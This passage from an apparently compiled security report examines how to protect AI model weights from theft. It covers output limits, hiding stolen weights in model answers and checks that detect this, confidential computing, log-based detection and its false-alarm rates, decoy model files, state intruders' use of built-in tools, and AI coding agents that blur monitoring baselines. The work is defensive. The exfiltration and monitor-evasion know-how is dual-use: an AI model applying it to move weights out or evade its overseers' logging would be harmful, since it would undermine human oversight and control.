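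*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, says the egress limits were still on the list in August. It also says that the company redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without revealing which six, and that the company believes no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop the most capable state attackers from stealing weights. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reports that the company's 2026 policy names RAND's SL4 in its security recommendations for the industry. A laboratory that fully followed the SL4 benchmark would need a hardware limit on everything that leaves the protected environment, including the model's answers to customers.

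### The dispute over output limits

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful for preventing theft, with little effect on legitimate work. Others said they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

The experts may disagree partly because they had different machines in mind. A research environment can produce small results, but a public service has to send answers to all its customers. Rinberg and colleagues report that companies that serve models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centers. For a one-terabyte model, SL4's suggested 5% limit would allow about 137 megabytes a day to be sent out.

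Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research post that the gap between the size of a model's weights and its total output could be smaller than it looks, at least for a laboratory's best model. A company that expected a model to generate vastly more text than it had seen in training would probably do better to spend more on training. The model's lifetime output should therefore be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and compression might close that gap. A weaker model outside the protected environment would predict each answer, and the strong model inside would send only what is needed to correct the prediction.

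The post considers a future model whose weights take up 100 terabytes and which writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people. If compression brings each token down to a tenth of a bit, the books total ten terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, they take up as much space as the weights, and at about four bytes, roughly the size of plain text, they take up 32 times as much. In a small experiment for Redwood Research, Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures.

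Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft by any means short of a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defense. In the Redwood Research post, he cautions that he is not a security expert. He also concedes that upload limits do not stop an intruder from running the model unsupervised on the company's own servers, which he considers less harmful than a stolen copy but still a serious problem.

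A high limit also lets an intruder hide stolen data in legitimate traffic. In a discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong, one reader calculated how long it would take to steal a 0.64-terabyte model by leaking 128 bytes in every customer session. The theft would take more than 40 years at ten million sessions a month, but only about five months at a billion.

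Rinberg and colleagues developed a check for leaks in which an intruder who controls the model server hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. A separate server repeats the model's calculation with the same random seed, the starting value for its random choices, and tests whether the model could plausibly have produced each token. The check takes less computation than generating the answer because the second server can process the finished text all at once. Small variations in the hardware's arithmetic sometimes make the results differ even when no data is hidden, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and an intruder can use that tolerance to hide some data.

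On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%, with fewer than 1% false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The estimate assumes that the intruder does not also control the checking server. If the intruder could first compress the weights 16 times, the theft would take less than two weeks. A company would then have to combine the check with a strict limit on total output to make the theft take months again.

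### What confidential computing adds

Output limits let code inside the protected environment read the weights but try to keep the weights from leaving. Confidential computing restricts which software can read the weights in memory. The processor runs chosen code in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and the hardware prevents software outside that area from reading the data inside, including the host's operating system and its administrator's software.

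Confidential computing blocks some memory reads that ordinary permissions cannot. Yama and the kernel's identity checks do not protect a model server from somebody who controls the kernel. With confidential computing, the weights should stay hidden even if the host's root user attaches a debugger from outside or a cloud provider's employee copies the server's memory. The protection has to cover the graphics processors as well, since they hold the weights during computation.

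How much the protected area blocks also depends on what is inside it. In many systems it holds a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Programs inside that machine can still inspect one another under the usual Linux rules, so a debugger that an intruder starts there has the same access as on an ordinary host.

The program that runs the model needs the weights in readable form to calculate with them. If that program is a Python interpreter that accepts whatever a researcher types, an intruder with the researcher's login can type an instruction to save the weights, and the hardware will execute it like any other instruction.

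RAND sets conditions for using confidential computing at SL4. The protected area must create the key that encrypts the weights and never release that key. It must run only code the organization has specified in advance, audited and signed, and that code must output only the model's response. The hardware must also resist physical attacks, which the GPU versions did not do in mid-2024.

Requiring signed code is in effect a very short allowlist enforced by hardware, so it suits a model server but not a research node.

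The experts who argued about output limits overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for production use. For SL5, RAND proposed a specialized device that would store the weights permanently and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning, but it knew of no existing device of this kind.

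On a research node, confidential computing can keep a cloud provider's staff or another customer on the same hardware away from the model weights. It does not protect the weights from the researcher's own account, so the organization still has to limit what that account can send out.

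## The case for watching how approved tools are used

An organization can't remove every approved program that an intruder might misuse, because its own staff need many of them. Supporters of monitoring would leave the tools in place, record how people use them, learn what normal use looks like and investigate anything unusual. A false alert usually takes an analyst a few minutes to check, which is less disruptive than stopping a researcher's job, as a wrong allowlist rule can.

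The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) set out this approach in a guide it wrote with five other American agencies and their counterparts in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They published it that February, after Chinese and Russian state intruders had used preinstalled tools to keep access to critical infrastructure. The agencies advise against blocking such tools indiscriminately because administrators rely on them, and they concede that there is "no foolproof solution" for preventing or detecting their misuse.

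### What the agencies found and recommended

The agencies drew on their investigations of real intrusions and on exercises in which their red teams broke into networks. CISA's red teams often misused installed tools in publicly known ways, and the defenders rarely noticed.

Many of these organizations had no baseline of normal activity, so their analysts could not tell which events were unusual. Others had never tuned their detection software and received more alerts than anyone could read. Default log settings left out much of what an investigator would need. Security staff often worked apart from the administrators whose habits they had to understand. In large organizations, an investigation could take several months while the intruder's access grew.

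The agencies also criticize a habit that comes directly from allowlisting. Administrators approve a tool for everyone because it is legitimate, including users who have no reason to run it. CISA calls this a common misconception and wants organizations to decide who may use each such tool, log use and attempted use, and raise an alert when someone exceeds the permitted use.

The guide recommends five detection practices, in order of priority:

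1. Keep detailed logs and send them to a separate central store where nobody can change existing entries.
2. Establish baselines for installed software, accounts and network traffic, and keep them current.
3. Use automation to compare all new activity with the baselines.
4. Tune the alerts so that analysts see fewer and more urgent ones.
5. Use software that profiles each user and machine across several kinds of log, which can reveal a stolen account.

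An intruder who gains control of a node can delete its local logs but not the copies already sent to the central store. Logging can also fail without an attack, since a software update may change what a machine records or forwards. CISA therefore tells defenders to test regularly that an event still reaches the store and triggers its alert. The store also needs protection, because the command-line arguments in a process log sometimes include passwords.

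The agencies recommend allowlisting alongside monitoring. An allowlist limits which programs can run, so analysts have fewer kinds of behavior to learn. CISA also suggests choosing a minimal set of administrative tools, logging their use extensively, and blocking or alerting on all others. For example, if everyone on a GPU cluster uses rsync for internal transfers, the use of a different copying program is worth asking about even when the transfer looks ordinary.

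### What Linux records when a program starts

For Linux, CISA recommends auditd, which records events that the kernel reports, or a similar tool from Microsoft. Ordinary users can edit their own shell's command history but not auditd's logs.

*Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of an auditd record for a program start, which lists the program and each of its arguments. Related records give the time, the working directory, the account and the process that started the program. From these, an analyst can reconstruct a chain of events, such as a login session that started a shell, which then started rsync.

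Linux also attaches a login identity to each session. The identity stays the same when the user switches to another account, so if an intruder with a researcher's login becomes root, later records still lead back to that login. According to Ubuntu's manual page for auditctl, the program that configures auditing, one setting makes this identity unchangeable but can cause problems in some containers. A job that the scheduler starts may have no login identity, because nobody logged in to that node. The analyst then has to match the record with the scheduler's list of who submitted which job.

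These records show little of what happens inside a program that is already running. A notebook's Python process may start at nine in the morning and run the user's code all day without starting another program, leaving a single entry in the process log for the day's work.

Monitoring the operating system more closely records some of this activity. *audit.rules(7)*, the manual page for Linux audit rules, describes rules that record chosen system calls, such as those that open files or network connections. The kernel checks every system call from every program against these rules, so each additional rule slows the machine. A training job that reads millions of small data files would also flood the log.

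A narrower kind of rule, called a watch, covers one file or directory. It can record when a program reads, writes or runs the file, or changes its attributes. A watch on a directory does not cover other storage mounted beneath it. GPU nodes commonly mount the shared storage that holds the weights this way, so the administrator has to cover that storage explicitly and confirm that a test read appears in the log.

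A watch on the weight file can show that Python opened it under the researcher's account, but not what Python did with the contents. Dower calls this problem "limited context" and compares it to a network monitor that detects a newly opened port but cannot identify which process opened it or what led up to it. Python's audit hooks were meant to supply this context, but standard Python comes with none installed. Until somebody installs one, auditing has almost no effect on speed but also records nothing.

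*PEP 551* (Dower, 2017), a companion proposal that its author later withdrew, advises administrators to collect as many of these events as possible and filter them afterward, because they often learn which events mattered only after they discover an attack. An audit hook should also write its log entry before it blocks anything. Dower considers detecting misuse more important than preventing it, arguing that early prevention generally pushes attackers toward methods that are harder to see.

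That ranking suits a long intrusion better than the theft of a file. If an intruder spends months exploring a network, a defender who notices in the second week prevents most of the harm. A defender who learns that the weights were stolen yesterday can reset the passwords but cannot undo the theft.

### Five million process starts a day

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 nodes and each node starts 5,000 processes a day. A detector that examines all five million and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the harmless ones would produce about 500 false alerts a day.

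If an intruder runs 20 commands on one of those days and the detector catches 90% of them, the analysts receive 518 alerts, of which 18, or about 3.5%, are real. On a day without an intruder, all 500 alerts are false. Attacks are so rare among five million events that even a detector with a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

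Reviewing 500 alerts at ten minutes each takes 83 hours, more than a full day's work for ten analysts. If they take the alerts in random order, they will reach any particular one after about four hours on average. An intruder with an uncapped connection could finish copying the weights well before then. Monitoring therefore protects weights much better when a limit on outgoing data slows the theft enough for someone to respond.

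A team that can examine 20 alerts a day would need a false-alarm rate of 0.0004% for this cluster. If the team groups alerts, it can use a less precise detector with a similar workload, because false alarms tend to repeat. One researcher's unusual script, running on 300 nodes, may cause 300 of the day's 500 alerts, and an analyst can dismiss those 300 together.

Process starts are also a small part of what a machine can log. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a single Windows machine installed a malicious Python package. The monitoring software collected 23,534 records in 189 minutes, including network connections and performance measurements, and only 345 concerned processes. At that rate, 1,000 machines would generate almost 180 million records a day. An organization that adds file, network and Python events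 to its process log gains context but has far more harmless events to sort.

### What detectors have achieved

Researchers have tried to reduce false alarms by training classifiers, programs that learn from examples to tell malicious commands from harmless ones. Real attacks are scarce, so much of this work is about where to get examples.

*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studied five Windows programs, including the certificate tool in the LOLBAS catalog, using anonymized command lines from customers of Microsoft's security software. The study trained a classifier with active learning, in which the classifier's output is used to select the commands an expert labels next. The method selected both commands that were hard to classify and ones that looked unusual for their class, and the classifier's performance leveled off in fewer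 than 30 rounds.

On 1,987 labeled commands, the classifier detected 96% of the malicious ones, with an average false-alarm rate of 2%. At that rate, the example cluster would produce 100,000 false alerts a day. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, because simpler rules had already wrongly flagged the harmless commands in the test, and such commands are harder to classify than typical ones. The study shows that a classifier can help sort suspicious commands, but not that it could screen everything a company runs.

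Trizna and colleagues worked on Linux, so their study is the most relevant to GPU nodes. They collected harmless commands from a company network of about 50,000 hosts that generated 12 million events a day. For attacks, they used reverse shells, in which the victim's machine connects out to the intruder's and gives the intruder a command prompt. They had few real examples, so they generated hundreds of thousands of variants from templates, filling in details partly from the company's own commands. They held out 30% of the templates for testing and took the harmless test commands from a month after the training data.

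At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the paper's best classifier detected 99.94% of the attacks. The same type of classifier detected about 7% when its training data included only one standard version of each attack, and existing detection rules found about 3%. However, the test used only about 235,000 harmless commands, so a rate of 0.001% means two or three false alarms, and one or two more would change the result considerably. The attacks were also synthetic, and a real intruder's commands may not resemble the templates used to generate them.

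Trizna and colleagues also tested anomaly detectors, which are trained only on harmless commands and flag whatever looks different. At the same strict false-alarm rate, these detected none of the attacks. This is a reason for caution about the agencies' advice to learn what is normal and look for departures. However, the detectors were given only the text of each command, without the user, host or time, all of which the agencies want in a baseline.

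The study is about reverse shells, so it is of limited use for the stolen account in the opening case. An intruder who can log in to the research node already has a command prompt and does not need a reverse shell. A reverse shell detector may reveal how some other intruder got in, but a normal login followed by a file copy would not trigger it.

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage detector tested at Google on the company's logs from Linux, Windows, Mac and Chrome OS. Deliberately broad rules first discard clearly irrelevant commands. A classifier then scores the rest, and the system creates a ticket for an analyst if the score is high enough. The analysts' verdicts go back into the training data.

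One detector for living-off-the-land attacks started with six billion events a day. Broad rules passed about 2,000 of them to a classifier, which selected fewer than one a day. After the system merged duplicates, analysts received 0.15 tickets a day, or about one a week. The examples given for this detector are Windows programs.

These numbers show that a very large company can reduce its logs to a manageable number of tickets, but they do not measure how many attacks the detector misses. The engineers chose how many tickets they wanted, then set the classifier's threshold to produce roughly that number. They could have halved the number of tickets by raising the threshold, even if some of the tickets removed were for real attacks.

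Momeni and colleagues ran two reverse-shell classifiers over a year of distinct commands from the company. The classifier that learned from analysts' verdicts every day found 53 true cases with 30 false alarms, while the one that never changed after its first training found 43 true cases with 107 false alarms. Analysts' feedback clearly helped, but neither classifier's detection rate can be calculated because nobody knows the total number of true cases in that year.

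*SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, covers only Windows. It combines several ways of reading a command, including one that examines individual characters and one that looks at recent commands together. More than half of its 6,613 harmless commands came from 50 company workstations over six months, and the rest came from public administrative scripts and automated system tasks. Its 436 malicious commands came from reports on known attacker groups, security exercises and LOLBAS.

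Shoeb and colleagues' system detected 81.8% of the malicious commands at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That rate amounts to about one false alarm in the test set of 1,058 commands, but it would mean 5,000 a day on the example cluster. The system's separate anomaly detector flags about 5% of harmless commands, which would mean 250,000 false alarms a day on the same cluster. They suggest using this detector only as an optional aid for analysts, after further adjustment.

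They also tested several detectors on 50 malicious commands from a documented state campaign and 50 harmless commands that used the same tools. An ordinary language classifier that had been more than 99% accurate on the earlier test caught only 58% of the malicious commands. The earlier test had 15 harmless commands for every malicious one, so a detector that never raised an alert would have been about 94% accurate. SENTINEL caught 94% of the malicious commands but wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a product, and buyers should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

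| Study | Systems | Data | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongun and colleagues, 2021 | Windows | Commands from Microsoft customers | 96% | 2% of harmless commands that rules had flagged |
| Trizna and colleagues, 2024 | Linux | Real harmless commands, synthetic attacks | 99.94% | 0.001% |
| Momeni and colleagues, 2025, reverse shells | Several, including Linux | A year of Google's commands | Unknown; 53 cases found | 30 in the year |
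| Momeni and colleagues, 2025, living off the land | Windows programs in the examples | Google's daily logs | Unknown | Unknown; 0.15 tickets a day, true or false |
| Shoeb and colleagues, 2026 | Windows | Partly workstation logs, with documented and exercise attacks | 81.8% | 0.1% |

None of these studies tested a research cluster. Shoeb and colleagues write that no labeled Linux collection is yet as detailed as the Windows material in LOLBAS. An organization that wants to monitor GPU nodes should measure the false alarm rate on its own commands before trusting a published one.

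### Decoy model files

A decoy avoids much of the base-rate problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The organization creates a file that looks like a valuable model, places it where an intruder searching for weights might find it, and raises an alert if anybody opens it. Security engineers often call such a decoy a canary.

The watches described above can provide this alarm. The kernel reports a read of the decoy whether the program is Python, rsync or a text viewer, so the defender does not need a list of suspicious tools. If the decoy is in an object store, the store's access log can serve the same purpose. An alert from a decoy that raises one a month deserves more attention than an alert from a classifier that raises 500 a day.

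NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a different alarm, built into a decoy model file. Pickle files can carry instructions that run when the file is loaded. When somebody loads the decoy, these instructions look up a unique domain name, and a monitoring service recognizes the name and sends an alert. NVIDIA reports that well-placed decoys have few false alarms and need almost no maintenance, so they can be left in place for months.

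This alarm goes off when somebody loads the model, which may be after they have copied it. It can still work on a computer outside the organization, where a file watch has no effect, if that computer runs the instructions in the file and can reach the internet. But an organization that has moved to safer formats would do better to put its alarm on the storage than to bring pickle files back.

Decoy files on a shared cluster can cause false alarms. A nightly backup that reads every file would trigger one each time it runs, and a virus scanner or file indexer could do the same. The administrator can keep the decoy out of the directories these programs read or make a narrow exception for the backup's service account. A curious researcher may also open the decoy, but one conversation is enough to resolve that alert.

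An intruder who never touches the decoy sets off no alarm, so defenders also need to monitor reads of the real weights. On a node that serves a model, one service account reads the weights when the server starts, and a read by any other account is a strong sign of an intrusion. Reads are a weaker sign on research machines, where jobs read the real weights all day, and a decoy there helps mainly against an intruder who is still looking around.

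### What counts as normal on a research cluster

CISA's examples of behavior that should make a defender suspicious include an ordinary office worker opening a command prompt, somebody logging in at an odd hour, and a text editor starting a program that transfers data over the network. All three are routine in a machine learning laboratory, where researchers work at command prompts, check on jobs at two in the morning and use editors that connect to remote nodes.

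Researchers' work also changes too quickly for monitoring to establish a stable baseline of normal activity. A researcher may spend March preparing data, April training a model and May examining its internals. Each change brings new libraries, larger transfers and different storage. A baseline that covers only the past month makes the first week of every project look suspicious, while one that covers a whole year may include so much varied activity that an intruder's copying looks normal.

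AI coding agents make it harder to tell an intruder from a legitimate user. In these agents, a language model writes and runs commands, reads the results and chooses what to run next, often under the account of the person who started the agent. While fixing one bug, an agent may search the file system, install a package, write a script, start a debugger and contact several servers. An intruder exploring the node from a stolen account would do many of the same things.

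Suppose a researcher runs 200 commands a day from an account shared with ten agents, each of which runs one command every ten seconds around the clock. The agents run 86,400 commands a day, more than 99% of the account's total. A profile of that account is based almost entirely on the agents' activity, so a change in the researcher's habits will hardly affect it.

The agencies had already found a milder form of this problem with vulnerability scanners and automated service accounts, which often take actions that look suspicious. The resulting log entries overwhelm analysts unless someone has categorized them. CISA recommends defining when each automated tool runs, which hosts it connects and which accounts it can affect. This is easy for a scanner that does the same job every night. A coding agent's commands vary by task, so its operator can limit its hosts and accounts but can't predict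 which commands it will run.

Retraining a detector on recent activity, as Google does, helps it adapt to new tools. But if analysts on a cluster full of agents dismiss hundreds of alerts about agents searching for files, the retrained classifier may label such searches harmless even when an intruder makes them.

Giving each agent its own account would remove much of the confusion. The researcher's account would again show mostly the researcher's work, and the agent's account would not need permission to read valuable weights. Many agents keep a transcript of the commands they run. If the organization stores those transcripts where the agents cannot change them, software can compare them with the kernel's process records. Some differences will be harmless, because one command often starts several programs. But a program that cannot be traced to any command in the transcript would be worth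 investigating, even if nobody can describe the account's normal behavior.

The commands run on a research cluster change more often than the lists of which accounts should read a particular model and which outside addresses a node needs. Those lists may stay the same for months, and alerts based on them do not require anyone to judge whether a shell command looks like research. The alerts work only if the organization keeps the lists short. A laboratory that lets every researcher and agent read every checkpoint has no short list of accounts to monitor.

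## How much do state intruders lose when they cannot bring new programs?

An allowlist blocks programs that intruders bring in, so its value against a state group depends on how much the group needs such programs. If the group depends heavily on its own programs, a strict list is worth maintaining even on a node that has to keep Python. If the group can manage with what is already installed, the same effort would do more good in file permissions, limits on outgoing data or monitoring. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, is a well-documented test case. It spent years inside American utilities and telecommunications networks and installed very little software there.

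### What Volt Typhoon did with Windows' own tools

Microsoft (2023) disclosed the group in May of that year and traced its activity to mid-2021. The victims were in Guam and elsewhere in the United States, in nine sectors that included communications, utilities, transportation, government and education. Guam matters because it hosts large American bases, and military communications there often travel over commercial networks (OODA Loop, 2023). Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

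In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the American agencies that investigated the intrusions expressed high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switchgear. The agencies had confirmed intrusions mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. At some victims, they found signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years, which means the intrusions began well before the date Microsoft gave. China denies any involvement.

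The group usually got in through a flaw in an internet-facing firewall, router or remote-access gateway. It then looked for an administrator's login, which it sometimes found stored on the device, and connected through the victim's own remote-access system. It could then work much as an administrator does. It used PowerShell to search security logs for who had logged in and when, and Windows' remote desktop to move between servers.

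Their main target inside a network was the domain controller, the Windows server that stores user accounts. They used backup and directory tools that come with Windows to copy its database of accounts and password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords). They probably worked out the passwords on their own machines, where no victim's allowlist applies. CISA describes one victim where the group probably copied this database from three domain controllers over four years, which would have kept its stolen logins current as people changed their passwords.

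Over nine months, the intruders at one water utility moved to a file server, a domain controller and a server that managed virtual machines and was next to the control systems. A remote-login program on that last server had saved connections that may have let them reach water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA also reports that in one confirmed case the group compressed documents about control equipment and probably sent them out over Windows' file-sharing protocol.

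An intruder with the researcher's login on a GPU node would need fewer steps than Volt Typhoon did, because the researcher's account can already read the weights. Volt Typhoon had to find an administrator's login before it could reach what it wanted. The files it stole were also much smaller than a frontier model, so the campaign is better evidence about getting in and staying in than about moving weights out.

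### How investigators noticed the group

Volt Typhoon was hard to find because it used built-in tools. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy of the May 2023 advisory from American and allied agencies, such tools blend in with normal administration, do not trigger security products that alert on new programs, and leave little in logs with default settings.

Tom Burt, who oversaw Microsoft's threat intelligence, said its analysts discovered the group "while investigating intrusion activity impacting a U.S. port". Tom's Hardware reported that the port was Houston's and that the first traces dated from 2021, so more than a year passed before Microsoft described the group publicly.

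The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* reports that the utility serving Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of the intrusion when the FBI called its assistant general manager on a Friday in November 2023, and that agents arrived the following Monday. Dragos, an industrial security firm, found that the intruders had been inside since February. They had taken data, and Dragos said they were after operating procedures and layouts of the energy grid. MITRE's *Dark Reading* attributes the entry to a year-old firewall flaw and credits the utility's segmented network with keeping the intruders out of its control systems.

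Segmentation restricts which machines can connect to each other, whatever programs they run, so it still worked against intruders who used approved tools. An allowlist would have had few unfamiliar files to block, so it would have logged few blocked attempts. Littleton is a single small utility, but the intruders were there for ten months, far longer than the 13 minutes it takes to transfer a terabyte over a fast data center connection.

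### The programs Volt Typhoon did bring

Volt Typhoon reportedly used mostly, but not only, preinstalled tools. Microsoft wrote that the group relied "almost exclusively" on living off the land, and CISA wrote that it "rarely" used malware after getting in. Both list exceptions, as does the May 2023 advisory.

The most important programs the group brought were proxy clients, which carry an intruder's traffic between a victim's network and an outside server. Microsoft published the hashes of 19 custom copies of one such client, although it rarely saw the group use them. CISA found two proxy clients on one victim's servers, with names similar to those of ordinary services. The group also brought Mimikatz, a well-known program for extracting passwords from memory, and a free forensic tool that copies all of a computer's memory.

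The reports seem to differ about Impacket, a collection of Python tools for working with network protocols. Microsoft describes the group's use of it as rare, while the agencies wrote in May 2023 that the group used it regularly. They may be describing different uses, since Microsoft meant custom versions that relayed the group's connections and the agencies meant a tool for running commands on another computer.

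| Software | Where it ran | Would a strict allowlist there have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell and Windows administration tools | Victims' computers | No, unless the administrator had left them off the list |
| Proxy clients | Victims' servers | Yes |
| Mimikatz | A victim's server | Yes, as a compiled program |
| Memory-copying tool | Domain controllers | Yes, unless the list approved its publisher |
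| Impacket's remote-command tool | Usually a different machine from the one it controls | Not on the controlled machine, which runs only Windows' own programs |
| Web shells (scripts that take an intruder's commands through a web server) | Victims' web servers | Usually not, because the approved web server reads them as scripts |

The type of rule would have mattered too. In one case, the intruders downloaded an outdated version of a genuine Microsoft library into an unusual directory and used it to extract passwords. If the allowlist checked libraries, a rule tied to the library's usual directory or to the current version's hash would have blocked the file, but a rule that approved everything signed by Microsoft could have let it load.

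The same group also used a preinstalled substitute for nearly every program in the table that an allowlist would have blocked. It could copy the domain controller's database instead of running Mimikatz. It could replace a proxy client by logging in through the victim's remote-access system or by using a Windows network tool that forwards traffic from one machine to another. CISA found the group using that tool at the victim where it had installed the two proxy clients.

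The substitutes were not always as good. The proxy client could encrypt and compress its traffic and find servers behind a firewall. Windows' forwarding tool requires administrator privileges and writes its settings to the registry, its store of configuration data, where a defender can look for them. A strict allowlist on those servers would therefore have deprived Volt Typhoon of a well-hidden connection and made the replacement easier for investigators to find. It probably wouldn't have kept the group from the account database or the file server.

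### Silent Train and the routers in between

Volt Typhoon "lived off the land" only inside its victims' networks. To reach those networks, the group took over other people's equipment, often with malware, and used it to relay traffic. One such relay network, the KV Botnet, consisted mainly of vulnerable Cisco and NetGear routers, according to an April 2026 advisory from the FBI and its partners. American authorities disrupted the botnet around the start of 2024. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet* later reported that the ratings company SecurityScorecard had found the botnet was back with the same core infrastructure.

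Volt Typhoon has since relied more on relays that last only a few hours. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen. The researchers call the operation Silent Train and date it to late 2023. Volt Typhoon links several hijacked devices into a chain, works through it for about four hours on average, then cleans up and takes it apart. It can build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes.

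Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications companies, defense contractors, universities and IT firms. The operation has used more than 27 classes of device, and the group reserved particular types for particular positions in the chain. The group also exploited zero-days, flaws that the vendor did not yet know about or had not fixed, in several products that companies use to manage their networks. The researchers warn that they have missed some of the group's activity because the chains disappear so quickly.

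None of that software runs on the intruders' final target. An allowlist on a GPU node has no effect on a hijacked home router, and owners of firewalls and similar appliances often cannot install an allowlist on them. The relays also weaken a common form of monitoring, alerts for logins from distant countries. In the campaign that the May 2023 advisory describes, much of the traffic came from internet providers in the victim's own area, so such alerts would have missed it.

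However, relays may slow an intruder who is stealing weights. If the slowest device in a chain passes 100 megabits per second, a four-hour session carries 180 gigabytes, so two terabytes of weights would take more than 11 sessions. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16, the low end of the estimate by Brown and colleagues, would reduce them to 125 gigabytes, which would fit in one session. An intruder might also send the weights to a rented storage account and use the relay only to give instructions.

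### Intruders who brought a full set of tools

Other Chinese groups bring far more software. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), a joint advisory with agencies from six other countries, covers Integrity Technology Group and the intruders it equips. They combined large botnets, their own VPN servers and hacking tools with living off the land. The evidence came from several FBI investigations. Victims included government bodies, manufacturers, health care organizations and IT companies in the United States, as well as organizations in Southeast Asia and Africa.

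The company has contracts with the Chinese government, according to the Justice Department (2026). The department seized two of the company's tools on October 8, the day the advisory appeared. MicroScan uses hijacked household devices to search networks for known flaws, and FishHub was used for targeted phishing. ASD reports that an earlier botnet controlled by the company had infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

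*UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China's Integrity Technology Group* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the intruders' tools. MicroScan has over 1,300 scripts, each testing for particular weaknesses. Another tool guesses passwords for Microsoft email accounts. The intruders installed VPN clients on victims' devices to hide their connections, used a program that tricks a domain controller into sending account data, and collected email with a PHP script and a command-line program.

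An allowlist would probably not have crippled these intruders, because most of their tools did not need to run on a victim's computer. MicroScan tests a network from outside. The password guesser and the email program work against accounts that anyone can reach over the internet. Only the VPN clients clearly ran on victims' devices, and a strict allowlist would have blocked those unless the organization used the same product. The program that deceived the domain controller could have run on a victim's machine or on one that the intruders had connected to the network.

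Intruders can steal model weights in much the same way as they stole the emails. If an object store accepts connections from the open internet, an intruder who steals its credentials can download the weights to their own computer with any program they like. The download bypasses the GPU node, so the node's allowlist can't block it and its logs don't record it. To prevent this, the administrator has to make the store refuse connections from outside the organization's network.

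The intruders did not need new flaws either. The advisory lists eight flaws, with identifiers from 2014 to 2023. The first three actions it recommends are turning off unused services, checking user input to web applications, and requiring two-factor authentication at login.

State intruders who bring their own programs are probably more typical than Volt Typhoon. TechNadu, summarizing a review of 2025 by Cisco's security researchers, says that China-linked groups keep their access with web shells, custom backdoors and tunneling tools, while Russian groups often install common malware. The FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes another group that built its own platforms for breaking into networks. A strict allowlist would disrupt at least some of these groups' routines. It is unclear how long the disruption would last, since Volt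 Typhoon shows that a capable group can work without most such tools.

### What the prevalence figures count

Several published percentages relate to how common living off the land is, but they measure different things. In the first large count, a 2021 study called *Survivalism*, Barr-Smith and colleagues checked whether nearly 32 million samples of Windows malware started programs that come with Windows. On average, about 9% did. Among samples linked to advanced persistent threats, the share was about 26%.

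Each of those samples was itself a program that someone had brought to the machine, so an allowlist that blocked it would also have stopped it from using Windows' own tools. The study shows that skilled groups' malware uses preinstalled tools more often than ordinary malware does, but it can't show how often intruders manage without malware, because such intrusions would leave no sample to count.

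Security vendors' figures are newer and much higher. The American company CrowdStrike classed 79% of its detections in 2024 as "malware-free", up from 40% in 2019. It has defined the term to mean that the intruder's first steps didn't write a file to disk, so the category includes code that runs only in memory and remote logins with stolen passwords. Bitdefender, a Romanian company, analyzed 700,000 security incidents in 2025 and found that 84% of the serious ones involved living-off-the-land tools.

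Bitdefender's figure counts any attack in which the intruder used a preinstalled tool at any point. It would include an attack that began with a malicious attachment, continued with PowerShell and ended with ransomware, even though an allowlist could have stopped that attack at the attachment or the ransomware. It would also include the intrusions by Volt Typhoon and Integrity Technology Group, which depended on outside programs to very different degrees.

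Both vendors also see mainly their own customers' computers, most of which run Windows in ordinary offices. None of the three figures measures how many attacks could have reached their goal without any outside program, which is needed to estimate how much an allowlist would hinder intruders.

### ShadowRay and attacks on GPU clusters

The clearest public record of intruders on machine learning hosts concerns Ray, an open-source system that runs Python programs across many machines. Companies use it to train and serve models. Ray was designed for private networks, and by default its job interface ran code for anyone who could connect to it. Some owners left that interface open to the internet.

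In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that intruders had been taking over such clusters since September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The intruders submitted jobs to Ray just as a researcher would. They collected database passwords, remote-login keys and access tokens for other companies' AI services from the clusters, and installed cryptocurrency miners on many of them.

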